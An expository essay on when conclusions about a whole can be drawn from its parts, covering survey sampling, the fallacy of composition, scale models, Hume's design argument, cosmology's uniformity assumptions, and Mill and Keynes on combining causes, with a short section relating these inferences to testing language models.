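# Whether a whole can be judged by the behaviour of its parts

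## What it means to judge a whole by its parts

To judge a whole by its parts is to observe a small portion of something and draw a conclusion about all of it. A doctor does this with a few millilitres of blood, and a pollster with a thousand voters. A local observation is made in one part, one place, one case or one size of a system. A global property belongs to the whole system, such as an economy's output or a machine's weight. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers have all asked when local observations support conclusions about global properties. Their answers are hard to compare because people ordinarily use much the same words for four different inferences: from a sample to a population, from parts to the thing they make up, from a small version to a large one, and from one region or period to the rest. Any one of these inferences can fail even when the other three are sound.

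### From a sample to a population

A cook tastes a spoonful of soup and decides that the pot needs salt. Gregory Clark used this example in the Ottawa Citizen in 1941 to explain the Gallup Poll to Canadians, in a passage that Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling* reprints. Clark's cook stirs the whole cauldron thoroughly before tasting, rather than taking a bit from the top, middle and bottom, and once the soup is stirred, the size of the pot hardly matters.

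Pollsters draw people at random to try to get a fair sample, meaning a set of observed cases that does not differ systematically from the unobserved ones. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Reasoning from Samples*, called a sample random if the method of drawing it would, in the long run, pick any one individual as often as any other.

A large sample can still give a poor estimate of the whole if it is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey, which recruited people through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 respondents per wave, but the official figure fell within its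 margin of error in ten of eleven waves. At its worst, the Facebook survey estimated national uptake no more accurately than a random sample of ten people would have.

The reason lies in an exact formula for the error of a survey average:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the spread of answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. Random drawing, like stirring, keeps ρ very close to zero. Scientific American gives an estimate of about −0.005 for ρ in polling on Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote. Even a correlation this small matters when 2.3 million responses come from 230 million eligible voters. The square root is then about 10, and σ for an evenly split question is 0.5, so the error is about 0.005 × 10 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which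 is the typical error of a properly random sample of 400 people.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the vaccine surveys, argues that no single number sums up a survey's fitness for every purpose. The point is fair, because a sample that is useless for one question can be representative enough for another. In May 2021, when the Facebook survey's national figure was far off, it still ranked the states in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation with the official figures was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, though in March it had been only 0.31.

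Peirce added that the investigator must decide which property to look for before looking at the sample, a condition people break more often. To show why it matters, he took five names from evenly spaced pages of a biographical index and looked for patterns. Of the four people with known birth years, three were born in a year ending in zero, compared with about one in ten eminent people overall. Any small sample will be odd in some respect, so someone who searches for an oddity afterwards will find one, even if the sample was random.

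### From parts to the thing they make up

The second inference goes from the parts of an object to the object itself. In the standard example, from the logician Irving Copi, someone concludes that a machine is light because every part of it is light. The reasoning is faulty even if the arguer has weighed every part, so the problem is not sampling.

Someone who argues that a machine is light because each of its parts is light lacks a rule of combination, which states how the parts' behaviour adds up or interacts to produce the behaviour of the whole. For weight, the rule is addition. Ten thousand parts of fifty grams each make a machine of half a tonne, so the machine is heavy even though every part is light. With the same rule, anyone who knows the number of parts and the weight of each can correctly infer the machine's weight without weighing it.

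Different kinds of wholes need different rules for combining their parts. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, collects examples that logic textbooks tend to treat as one. A bus burns more fuel than a car, but it does not follow that all buses together burn more than all cars. The only missing information is how many of each there are. A farmer gains by grazing cattle on common land, but if every farmer does the same, they may all lose. Knowing the number of farmers is not enough here, because each farmer's cattle eat grass that the others were relying on, so what grazing is worth to one farmer depends on what the rest do. A rule of combination for the commons has to describe this interaction.

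Whether the parts are good evidence about a whole depends partly on the kind of whole. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* distinguishes a composite, whose parts interact, from a class, which only has members, and from a statistic about a class, such as an average. A fair sample of farmers is good evidence about the average farmer, but it may be very poor evidence about the commons, where the farmers interact.

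### From a small version to a large one

In the eighteenth century Ivan Kulibin, a self-taught mechanic in St Petersburg, proposed to cross the river Neva with a single wooden arch of 980 feet, and he built a 98-foot model of it. An old Encyclopaedia Britannica article, *Neva*, includes a report by a visitor named Coxe, who thought the plan sounded almost fanciful until he inspected the model. His informants told him that it had borne a heavy load without bending, and that the load was far greater "in proportion to its size" than any the finished bridge would have to carry. Coxe concluded that the bridge was practicable, but nobody built it.

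The phrase "in proportion to its size" matters because a bridge's weight grows faster than the cross-sections of its beams. A bridge ten times as long, wide and deep as its model contains a thousand times as much timber, but its beams' cross-sections are only a hundred times as large, so its own weight puts ten times as much stress on each square inch. It is unclear from Coxe's report whether the comparison allowed for this. It could have, since the mathematician Leonhard Euler published a rule in 1766 for working out the strength of a bridge from the strength of its model. Holzer (2010), in *Hölzerne Bogenbrücken und Modellstatik von Perrault bis Euler*, remarks that by the time Euler had worked out how to use such models, their heyday was over and calculation was replacing them.

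This mistake was familiar in antiquity. Vitruvius writes in *The Ten Books on Architecture* that an architect named Callias showed the people of Rhodes a model of a crane that could seize a siege tower and lift it over the city wall. The Rhodians were so impressed that they gave him the salary of their own architect, Diognetus. When a real siege tower threatened the city, Callias said that lifting it was impossible.

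A model is a reliable guide only if it has similarity of scale, meaning that the small system and the large one obey the same law because the ratios that govern them are equal. Engineers can sometimes achieve this. *Physical Models* (Addis, 2020) describes an experimental concrete dam 18.3 metres high at Stevenson Creek, California, and a concrete model of it at one-twelfth the size. Water a twelfth as deep exerts only a twelfth of the pressure, so the researchers loaded the model with mercury, which is about 13.5 times as dense as water. This brought the pressure on the model close to the pressure on the large dam, and the measurements from the two agreed closely. Addis also notes that small masonry models scale up in simple proportion, but that most engineering phenomena do not.

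### From one region or period to all others

*Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument*, a textbook by Eric Dayton and Kristin Rodier, gives the example of pollsters in Florida, California and Maine who find that 55 per cent of the people they ask spend at least fourteen days a year near the ocean, and conclude that 55 per cent of Americans do. The sample may have been fair within those states, but the pollsters are wrong to apply the result to states like Kansas, which has no coast.

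This inference needs uniformity across places and times, meaning that the property must be the same, or vary in a known way, between the cases observed and the cases the conclusion covers. In the poll, a lack of uniformity across places is much like an unfair sample, and asking people in Kansas would fix both. Changes over time are harder to deal with, because nobody can draw a sample from next year. The Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine uptake was only a few points out in January 2021, but anyone who had checked it then and kept trusting it would have been 17 points wrong by May.

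The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that all such reasoning rested on a general "uniformity of nature". Peirce found this too vague to be useful. Any two things have countless similarities and countless differences, so the claim that similar circumstances bring similar events is either false or unhelpful. Peirce granted that knowing a particular uniformity strengthens the inference, for instance that a certain trait, if found in one member of a species, tends to belong to them all. It is harder to explain how anyone could know that such a uniformity holds in places they have never seen, and David Hume's doubts about reasoning from one corner of the universe to the rest apply directly to this question.

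### Two fallacies that look alike

One of these failures, hasty generalisation, is drawing a general rule from cases that are too few or too unusual to support it. Another, the fallacy of composition, is inferring that a whole has a property from nothing more than the fact that its parts have it.

A sports team can illustrate the difference between the fallacy of composition and hasty generalisation. Suppose a scout watches every player on a team, finds each one excellent, and concludes that the team is excellent. This isn't hasty, because the scout has seen every player, but it is still the fallacy of composition, because excellent players may play badly together. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* makes the same point with a team of excellent researchers who cannot cooperate.) A second scout watches only the star centre and concludes that every player on the team is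 excellent. This is only hasty generalisation, because the conclusion is about the individual players and not the team as a unit.

Hasty generalisation and the fallacy of composition are easy to confuse, even with the definitions at hand. Dayton and Rodier illustrate hasty generalisation with an inference from the star centre to the excellence of the team, which makes both mistakes.

Composition has the longer history. Aristotle discussed it, and Christian Plantin's *Composition and Division* illustrates one of Aristotle's examples with furniture. A person who can carry the table, and can carry the cupboard, cannot necessarily carry both together. Richard Whately wrote in 1826 that there was "no Fallacy more common, or more likely to deceive", and economists have tended to agree. Paul Krugman blamed the length of the recession that followed 2008 on governments that ran a national economy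 by the rules of a household. A family that cuts its spending saves money, but one family's spending is another's income, so when all families cut at once they may all end up poorer.

The words "without further grounds" matter in the definition. Finocchiaro points out that an argument from parts to whole can fail as a strict deduction and still provide some evidence. Excellent players, for example, tend to make good teams. Philosophers have also proposed tests for when a property carries over from the parts to the whole.

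### Language models, prompts and agents

The same inferences appear in the study of artificial intelligence, which uses a few terms that need defining. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes using examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Developers usually train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. A prompt is the text someone gives the model, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Its output names an action, such as running a program or searching the web, other software carries out the action, and the result goes into the next prompt. Agents often work alongside other agents, and one agent's messages become part of another's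 prompts.

A tester who rates a model after reading five hundred of its answers is judging it from a sample. A researcher who explains the model by tracing a few components inside the network is arguing from parts to the whole. Developers who train a small model to forecast how a large one will behave are reasoning from small scale to large, as Kulibin did. A company that tests a model in spring and relies on it in autumn is assuming that it will behave the same way at both times.

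### Four positions

One view, which goes back to Hume, is that a part is not a reliable guide to the whole. A second is that the parts determine what the whole is like, so anyone who knows the parts and the rule for combining them can work out the rest. A third is that a law measured at one size can be applied at another when similarity of scale holds. A fourth view, opposed to all of these, is that large wholes have emergent properties, which the parts do not have individually and which no study of the parts would reveal.

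These views differ on four questions, and the answers can vary from system to system. Do the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, as bricks on a scale do but farmers on a commons do not? Does the whole divide into separate pieces, so that someone can study one without considering the others? Do the same laws hold when the system's size changes, as they did for the dam with its mercury? Are the observed cases typical of the unobserved ones?

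## The view that a part is no guide to the whole: Hume's argument

In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death, three friends argue about what people can learn about God by observing the world. Cleanthes thinks that the order in nature points to an intelligent designer. Demea prefers to base religion on faith and abstract proofs. Philo is the sceptic, and most readers think his views are closest to Hume's. The argument about parts and wholes comes in Part II, which Hume Texts Online reproduces in full. The argument concerns theology, but most of Philo's objections apply to any inference from a small region to everything there is.

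### Cleanthes' argument from design

Cleanthes says the world is "nothing but one great machine", which divides into smaller machines, and those into smaller ones still. The parts fit one another closely and serve purposes, as the parts of manufactured things do. Manufactured things come from minds, and similar effects have similar causes, so he concludes that the author of nature is probably something like a human mind, though far greater.

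Barker (1989), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Hume's Dialogues*, sets out the form of this reasoning. Watches, ships and buildings have parts that work together, and they had designers. The world's parts also work together, so it probably had a designer too. Earlier philosophers, such as Thomas Aquinas, had usually offered a strict proof with the premise that natural things act by design. But anyone who doubts that the world has a designer will doubt that premise just as much. Hume gave Cleanthes a better version, which starts from observation and claims only to make its conclusion more probable. The more closely the world resembles a watch, the more probable the conclusion, but Barker notes that no formal procedure can measure this resemblance.

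Philo restates Cleanthes' argument before attacking it. Without experience, he says, nobody could rule out that matter arranges itself. Experience shows that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, and that stone and mortar never form a house without an architect. Since people know only from experience that such order comes from minds, the conclusion can be no stronger than the experience behind it.

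### Philo's objections

Philo begins by arguing that evidence weakens as cases differ. Someone who has found that blood circulates in many people can be sure that it circulates in the next person. Someone who has seen it circulate only in frogs and fishes can strongly presume, but not be sure, that it does so in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is weaker still, and Philo remarks that those who hastily drew it turned out to be wrong. A universe is so unlike a house that an inference from one to the other is at best a guess. Any change of circumstances, including size, may matter, and it takes new experiments to show that it does not.

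Cleanthes objects that the resemblance is not so slight. He argues that stairs are plainly made for legs to climb, and that legs are just as plainly suited to climbing. He admits that the inference to a designer is less certain for legs than for stairs, but he won't call it a guess. Barker finds the comparison poor because people have plenty of experience of how stairs are made, while Cleanthes has no comparable evidence that structures like legs come only from design.

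Philo then objects to choosing thought as the cause of everything. Thought is one of many causes in nature, along with heat, cold, attraction, repulsion and "a hundred others". Even if one part's effect on another could reveal the origin of the whole, which Philo denies, he sees no reason to select "this little agitation of the brain which we call thought". He says people favour it because it is their own. Later in the *Dialogues* he constructs similar arguments for rival conclusions. The world looks rather like an animal, so perhaps it was born, or like a vegetable, so perhaps it grew from a seed, though he believes neither conclusion. On Barker's reconstruction, these arguments are about as good as Cleanthes' own, and since they lead to different conclusions, none of them can be strong.

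Philo's next objection applies to parts and wholes in general. He asks whether watching a hair grow could teach anyone how a man comes into being, or whether perfect knowledge of how a leaf blows could explain how a tree grows. He suggests that the "great disproportion" between part and whole rules out any comparison. A larger sample would not help, because even studying every hair on a man's head would not show how he came into being.

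Philo also refuses to let one part serve as a rule for another part that is very remote from it. He sees no good reason to conclude that the inhabitants of other planets have anything like human thought. Nature works in so many different ways on this small globe, he argues, that nobody should expect it to repeat itself across an immense universe. He says that a peasant who takes the running of his household as the rule for governing kingdoms commits "a pardonable sophism" compared with someone who makes human thought the cause of all things. He doesn't explain why, but households and kingdoms are at least both human affairs, and there are other kingdoms to check the peasant's conclusion against. Krugman complained that governments after 2008 had reasoned like this peasant.

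Philo next concedes, for the sake of argument, that thought exists throughout the universe and is much more powerful elsewhere than it is here. It still would not follow that thought had formed the universe, because a world in the making may work differently from a finished one. Observing how a grown animal moves and feeds is a poor guide to how a foetus grows. So even a survey of every region of the present universe would give Cleanthes no evidence about its beginning.

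Finally, Philo says that the universe is "single, individual, without parallel". When two kinds of thing have always occurred together, anyone who sees one can infer the other. To infer a mind from a universe in this way, he says, people would need experience of how worlds originate, not just of how ships and cities are built.

These objections cover all four ways a local observation can mislead. Cleanthes has picked an unrepresentative cause, moved from parts to a whole, ignored a huge difference in size, and applied what he knows of one place and time to all others. If he answered one objection, he would still have to answer the rest.

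### Does the argument undercut itself?

In *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, Maurice Finocchiaro separates two charges that Philo makes in quick succession. Philo accuses Cleanthes of hasty generalisation, because many orderly things in nature come from causes such as heat and attraction, so Cleanthes has no right to treat design as typical. He also accuses him of the fallacy of composition, because the universe might not be like a machine even if all its parts were. Both charges concern how Cleanthes knows that the universe resembles a machine. Cleanthes invites his friends to contemplate "the whole", but nobody can observe the whole, so he must infer the resemblance from the parts.

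Cleanthes has a partial answer to the objection about composition. He claims not only that each part is like a machine but also that the parts fit together, and how parts fit together is evidence about the whole they form. But he has seen them fit together only in a small region, so he is still open to the charge of hasty generalisation.

Finocchiaro (2009), in *Meta-Argumentation in Hume's Critique of the Design Argument*, counts twelve criticisms in the *Dialogues* as a whole. They include a second hasty generalisation, from the present to the remote past, and the misapplication of a generalisation to a single case.

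Philo gives two reasons for the charge of composition, the disproportion between part and whole and the examples of the hair and the leaf. Finocchiaro points out that the examples are themselves an argument from analogy. This looks awkward, because Philo has just warned against analogies between unlike things, and a universe is not much like a man or a tree. He also seems to draw a lesson about all of nature from a few small parts of it, which is what he accuses Cleanthes of doing.

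Barker's account suggests a defence of Philo. Philo never attacks analogy in general, and he and Cleanthes both accept that some analogies are strong. When he brings up weak arguments for comparison, he is judging how well Cleanthes reasons, not predicting anything about the world. He therefore does not need the kind of observational support he demands of Cleanthes, and could even use imaginary cases. Finocchiaro doubts that analogy is the main thread of Philo's case, but agrees that the case does not rest on induction from observed instances.

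This defence establishes the modest conclusion that knowledge of a part does not always bring knowledge of the whole, because the hair is a counterexample and one is enough. Cleanthes must then give a reason to think his own case is different. Such reasons can exist. For example, a laboratory can now read a man's genome from the root of a single hair, because biologists know from studying whole organisms what the cells of a hair share with the rest of the body.

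The defence does not support the stronger conclusion that disproportion between part and whole bars all inference from one to the other. Doctors learn a great deal about a patient from a few millilitres of blood. To show that the universe is more like the man and his hair than the patient and his blood, Philo would need to know something about the universe as a whole, and by his own account nobody does. He can therefore say only that Cleanthes has not supported his conclusion.

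Philo finally accepts less than the strong conclusion. Loptson (2009), in *Commentary on Finocchiaro*, points to Part XII, where Philo grants that whatever caused the order in the universe probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence". Some interpreters think this concession is too slight to contradict anything Philo said earlier, and others think Hume was being ironic or giving conventional readers the ending they wanted. Loptson suggests that Hume sometimes argues by a higher standard of proof than people normally require, without giving up beliefs that fall short of it. If so, Part II shows that Cleanthes fails a very demanding test, but he could still have a little evidence.

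### Copernicus and the "other earths"

Cleanthes objects that Philo's standard would have ruled out Copernicus's theory, since someone could have asked the Copernicans whether they had seen other earths move. Philo interrupts to say that they had. The moon is another earth, he says, and it turns round its centre, and Venus is another earth too. Jupiter and Saturn have moons of their own, and all the planets go round the sun.

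Philo adds that astronomers had to prove these resemblances. The accepted view was that heavenly bodies were made of a different, unchangeable substance, so Galileo began with the moon and showed that, like the earth, it was round, dense and solid, had an uneven surface, and produced no light of its own. After similar findings about the planets, people could extend arguments from one body to another. Philo therefore allows some inferences from one part of the universe to another, provided that observation has first shown the parts to be similar.

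In Part III, also on Hume Texts Online, Cleanthes replies that Copernicans had to prove the similarity only because their opponents denied it. He thinks the likeness between nature and human art is too obvious to need proof. He imagines a voice from the clouds that gives wise instruction to every nation at the same moment, each in its own language. He also imagines a library of books that reproduce like plants and animals. He thinks nobody could open such a book and doubt that a mind produced the first one it descended from. The library is the harder case for Philo, because its books come from other books, as animals come from other animals, and no one has seen the first. The narrator reports that Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded", and Demea breaks in before he can answer.

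But Philo could have replied that a book that reasons about a subject resembles human books in thousands of details, so his rule permits a confident inference to a mind. An animal resembles a watch in far fewer respects. Charles Darwin later described a process that produces the order in animals without a designer. In *The Argument from Design*, Swinburne (1968) defends a version of the argument but writes that the theory of evolution had a devastating effect on people who accepted the eighteenth-century version. He prefers to start from the fact that nature obeys simple laws, which evolution does not explain.

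### Is uniqueness an obstacle?

*Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* (1992) isolates Philo's last point, that the uniqueness of the universe alone prevents us from drawing any conclusion about its cause or origin. If this is right, it counts against materialist theories of the universe's origin as much as religious ones.

Swinburne thinks that the principle is obviously wrong. Cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, and anthropologists about the origins of the human race, although each group has only one example to study. He adds that everything is unique under some descriptions but not others. The universe is the only universe, but it is also a number of material bodies in empty space, and so is the solar system. Swinburne also rejects the claim that people must have observed a kind of cause before they can infer it. Physicists concluded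 that gases consist of tiny particles because gases press on the walls of a container much as a crowd of moving billiard balls would.

Swinburne is right that uniqueness alone cannot be the obstacle. But his point about description settles less than it seems to, because, as Peirce observed, any two things have countless similarities, so some description will always put the universe in a class with something familiar. Membership of that class matters only if it bears on the conclusion. Anthropologists have fossils and other species for comparison, just as the Copernicans had Galileo's observations of the moon. Swinburne also declines to judge how strong the analogy between natural laws and human actions is. He says only that the argument depends on it, and Philo had begun by saying much the same.

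### How cosmologists infer the whole from a region

Cosmology is a better test, because it makes large claims about the universe from one small place within it. In *Philosophical Aspects of Cosmology*, Smeenk says cosmologists usually extrapolate from local physics. They apply general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, at lengths about 14 orders of magnitude greater than those at which physicists have tested it precisely. This method would fail if gravity within the solar system depended on conditions across the universe, because experiments here would not then reveal the laws that hold elsewhere. Smeenk regards its success as an empirical fact about this universe, in which such dependence is weak enough to ignore.

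The same laws of physics allow many different universes, so knowing the laws is not enough to infer the whole from a part. Light travels at a finite speed, so observers can receive signals only from a limited region. The philosophers David Malament and John Manchak proved that, for nearly any property of a universe's overall structure, one can construct a second universe that lacks the property but where every observer in the first has a counterpart who sees exactly the same things. Observers therefore cannot tell from what they see whether their own universe has the property.

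Cosmologists bridge the gap with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere and in every direction on large scales. Individual galaxies don't count against it, any more than grains of sand count against the claim that a beach is flat. Under this assumption Einstein's equations, which are normally very hard to solve, reduce to two simple ones about a single changing quantity, the scale factor R. As R grows, the distances between far-apart galaxies grow in proportion. One of the two equations is:

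(expansion rate)² = 8πGρ/3 − k/R² + Λ/3

The expansion rate is the speed at which R grows, divided by R. G is the strength of gravity, ρ is the density of matter and energy, k indicates whether space is flat or curved, and Λ is the cosmological constant, which can make the expansion speed up. An astronomer who measures ρ learns the density of one region. The cosmological principle assumes that matter and energy are spread evenly, so the same density holds for every region and a few such measurements fix the curvature and expansion of the whole universe.

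Early cosmologists had little evidence that the universe is the same everywhere on large scales. In the 1930s Edward Milne treated this as an axiom, while Richard Tolman valued it as a mathematical convenience and warned against mistaking a simple model for the actual universe. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe is also the same at all times. Surveys refuted this in the 1960s by finding more radio sources at great distances than their theory allowed. Light from distant sources left them long ago, so the excess meant that the universe had changed. The refutation shows that a principle of uniformity can be tested.

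### What the microwave background shows

The best evidence for uniformity across space is the cosmic microwave background, discovered in 1965. This is radiation left over from when the universe had cooled enough for atoms to form, and it reaches the earth from every direction at a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Once astronomers allow for the earth's motion, the temperature varies by only about one part in 100,000 across the sky.

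That evidence shows only how the sky looks from one place. The sky would look just as even to someone at the exact centre of a universe built in concentric shells. To exclude this, cosmologists add the Copernican principle, which holds that the earth is not in a special position. In 1968 Jürgen Ehlers, Pamela Geren and Rainer Sachs proved that if all observers who move along with the matter of an expanding universe see perfectly even background radiation, the universe has the uniform geometry that the simple equations assume. Later versions of the theorem cover the realistic case, in which the radiation is only almost even.

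Astronomers can learn indirectly how the sky looks from a distant galaxy, because hot gas in remote clusters of galaxies scatters some of the background radiation towards the earth. If the radiation reaching that gas were much hotter from one side than from another, the scattered light would be a mixture of temperatures, and its spectrum would show this. Such observations limit how uneven the sky can look from there, and so give cosmologists the kind of evidence that Copernicans got from the moon and Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017) concludes that work of this kind has turned the assumption of uniformity from a philosophical starting point into a tested one. The tests cover only the observed universe, and uniformity beyond it remains an extrapolation.

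### Two measurements that do not fit

According to the same encyclopedia entry, a mismatch between two measurements of the solar system's speed would show that the standard model of cosmology is substantially wrong. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to the background radiation, which makes the sky slightly warmer in the direction of travel. This motion should also make distant sources look slightly more numerous in that direction. If matter and radiation are both uniform on large scales, the two effects should give the same speed.

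So far the measured imbalances don't match the expected one. In 2021 a team led by Nathan Secrest counted 1.36 million quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, and found an imbalance across the sky more than twice as large as expected. In 2025 a team led by Lukas Böhme combined three surveys of radio sources and found one about 3.7 times as large as expected. A survey that detects faint sources better in one part of the sky than another would produce a false imbalance, so the excess may come from an unfair sample. But the quasar and radio catalogues come from different instruments, so a single fault is a less likely explanation. If the excess is real, either matter is less evenly spread than the cosmological principle requires, or matter and radiation are moving relative to one another across enormous distances.

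Astronomers also disagree about how fast the universe is expanding. Some measure the distances and speeds of fairly nearby galaxies. In 2025 a large collaboration that combined several such methods got a rate of about 73.5 kilometres per second for every megaparsec of distance (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). Others fit the standard model to the microwave background and calculate what the rate should be today, which gives about 67. The gap is much larger than the stated errors, but not everyone accepts that it is real. In the same year, a group led by Wendy Freedman used different stars to calibrate distances and reported a figure near 70.

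This disagreement bears less directly on the cosmological principle. If our region were unusually empty, it would expand faster than the average, and local measurements would mislead cosmologists about the whole. But the cause could also be an error in the distances, or something missing from the model's account of the early universe, in which case the principle would still hold. An odd result may also be a chance feature of this universe, and cosmologists have no other universes in which to see how often such features occur, a difficulty Philo would have recognised. Neither discrepancy had an agreed explanation at the end of 2025.

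### Present structure and origin

Swinburne's example of cosmology is a good reply to Philo on the present structure of the universe and on much of its history, where Philo's comparison with the foetus has lost most of its force. Because light takes time to arrive, telescopes show remote regions as they were when they were younger, so astronomers can observe galaxies at earlier stages of development. The amount of ordinary matter affects both how much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, formed in the first few minutes and the pattern of the background radiation released much later. Independent estimates from the two agree within their errors, and the amount is now known to about one per cent. From roughly one second after the Big Bang onwards, cosmologists rely largely on nuclear physics tested in laboratories.

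Hume's argument still applies to the very beginning of the universe, which is what the design argument is about. The energies then were far higher than any accelerator can reach, so physicists can test theories of the earliest moments only by their consequences for cosmology. One such theory, inflation, proposes that the universe briefly expanded extremely fast, which smoothed it out. Smeenk notes that, unless something else constrains the field that drove the expansion, theorists can devise a version of inflation to match any history they choose. Nor does the universe's present uniformity guarantee that it began that way, because Einstein's equations permit universes that look almost perfectly even for a long period but are very uneven before and after it.

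Modern versions of the design argument often begin from the constants of physics, such as the strengths of the forces. If some of these had been slightly different, complex structures and life could not have formed, so their actual values seem an extraordinary coincidence. Smeenk replies with Hume's point about experience. People judge everyday coincidences well because they have seen many similar cases and know roughly how often each outcome occurs. To call the constants improbable in the same sense, we would need a probability for each value they might have had, and physicists have no obvious way to assign one.

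## The view that parts and a rule of combination give the whole

Philo doubted that anyone could learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow. People who think that the parts determine the whole can agree with him, because he offers no rule that connects the growth of hairs to the growth of bodies. Where such a rule exists, people routinely work out the whole from its parts. Structural engineers add up the loads in a building before it is built. Astronomers combine the pulls of the sun and the planets to predict a comet's path, and economists use Charles Hulten's theorem to estimate how much a gain in one industry adds to a country's output. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) gives the example of a clock, whose behaviour follows from the arrangement of its springs, wheels and pendulum, together with laws of mechanics that also apply to things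 that are not clocks.

On this view, someone who commits the fallacy of composition has left out a premise. Gough and Daniel (2009), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, reconstruct such arguments by adding the premise that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole. That premise is false in general, though it holds in particular cases. Brown parts make a brown chair, but tasty ingredients do not always make a tasty goulash. The two arguments have the same form, so nobody can tell the good one from the bad one by form alone. A defender of the view would replace the general premise with a specific rule of combination, such as adding the weights of the parts to get the weight of the whole. The conclusion is then as reliable as the rule and the measurements.

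Broad describes the most ambitious version of this view in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), which also contains his discussion of clocks. In this version, there is only one kind of matter, every particle obeys the same elementary law whatever other particles are around it, and a single law of composition gives the behaviour of every group of particles. He thought much of its appeal was aesthetic. But one can infer a particular property of a particular kind of whole from its parts without accepting all of this.

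### Mill on causes that add and causes that do not

John Stuart Mill drew the basic distinction in "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). He observes that if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Each force has its full effect, so anyone who knows what each does alone can calculate what they do together. Mill called the principle that the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects the "Composition of Causes".

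The principle also covers causes that oppose each other. If a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, the water level may stay the same. The stream and the drain are still doing what they would do separately, but their effects cancel.

Chemical combination is different. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the sweet taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Mill thought this explained why people could deduce results in mechanics, while chemists had to test each new combination. He thought living things were harder still. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but nobody could predict from these substances that it would taste things.

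Mill nevertheless regarded addition as the general rule and chemical combination as the exception. Addition holds for every object in some respects. A compound weighs as much as its elements combined, for example, even when its taste and colour are unrelated to theirs. So whether someone can infer a property of water from hydrogen and oxygen depends on the property. They can infer its weight but, as far as Mill knew, not its taste.

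He also noticed that the effects of a cause can be additive over one range but not another. A certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may break it down chemically. These are different kinds of effect, so the third can't be calculated from the first by proportion.

Mill called laws "heteropathic" if they come into force only when causes combine chemically. These laws can themselves combine by addition. For example, nobody in Mill's time could deduce how water behaves from the behaviour of hydrogen and oxygen, but someone who has studied water in a jar can work out the weight of a lake and the pressure at its bottom. Mill hoped for something similar in biology. He thought people would never deduce the laws of life from the laws of the ingredients, but might deduce very complicated facts about living things from fairly simple laws of life.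 An investigator could discover those laws in simple combinations and then apply them to complex ones.

### Keynes on what induction assumes

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) made the bolder claim that scientists assume something like Mill's additive case whenever they generalise from experience. He took the uniformity of nature to mean only that the same total cause always has the same effect. He thought this principle too weak to be much use, because the universe may never be in exactly the same state twice, and nobody would know if it were. Scientists therefore need a way to learn from cases that are only partly alike.

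Parts and a rule of combination can give the whole if the world consists of what Keynes called "legal atoms", where "legal" refers to the laws of nature. Each legal atom has its own separate effect, which stays the same whatever else is present. A kilogram of sand, for example, adds a kilogram to a lorry's load however much the lorry already weighs. Someone who knows the atoms and their laws can work out what each contributes without knowing all the surrounding circumstances. Legal atoms need not be small. Keynes thought that people usually take the unit to be a single mind for mental events and, for physical events, an object that is small compared with the things we perceive.

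He then described a world without them, in which every arrangement of matter obeyed its own law, or tiny differences in shape or size put bodies under quite different laws. Nature could still be perfectly uniform, since the same arrangement would always lead to the same result. But hardly anyone would meet the same arrangement twice, so prediction would be impossible and induction useless. Seeing how a part behaved in one whole would give no reason to expect anything in particular of it in another.

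This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that every whole has its own laws and also hopes to learn those laws from experience. It is less serious for someone who thinks that there are only a limited number of kinds of whole, each with its own laws. Water may have laws that nobody can derive from the laws of hydrogen and oxygen, but the same laws apply to every glass of water, so a chemist who has studied one glass can predict how the next will behave. Without a rule of combination, though, the chemist cannot predict the behaviour of the first glass from that of the two gases. Keynes's definition also allows a quantity of water to serve as the legal atom when the question is about a lake.

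Keynes had identified an assumption that people make when they use induction. The assumption could be false in any particular field, and he did not think he had justified induction.

### Tests for when a property carries over

Even if the laws of the parts stay the same, a property of the parts may not be a property of the whole. Fallacy Files' *Composition* uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "expansive" for any property that a whole must have if all its parts have it. Visibility is expansive, because an object with visible parts is visible, but invisibility is not, because cells too small to see make up a visible body. The term is useful, but applying it requires already knowing which properties are expansive, and bad arguments from parts to whole lack that information.

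Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, propose two distinctions that would help people decide whether a property of the parts is also a property of the whole. The first is between absolute properties, which can be judged without comparing a thing to others, and relative ones, which require a comparison. Green is absolute, while "big" is relative, because a big mouse is still a small animal. The second is between unstructured wholes, such as the peas in a tin, and structured ones, such as a novel or a machine, in which the order of the parts matters. Only some properties depend on this structure.

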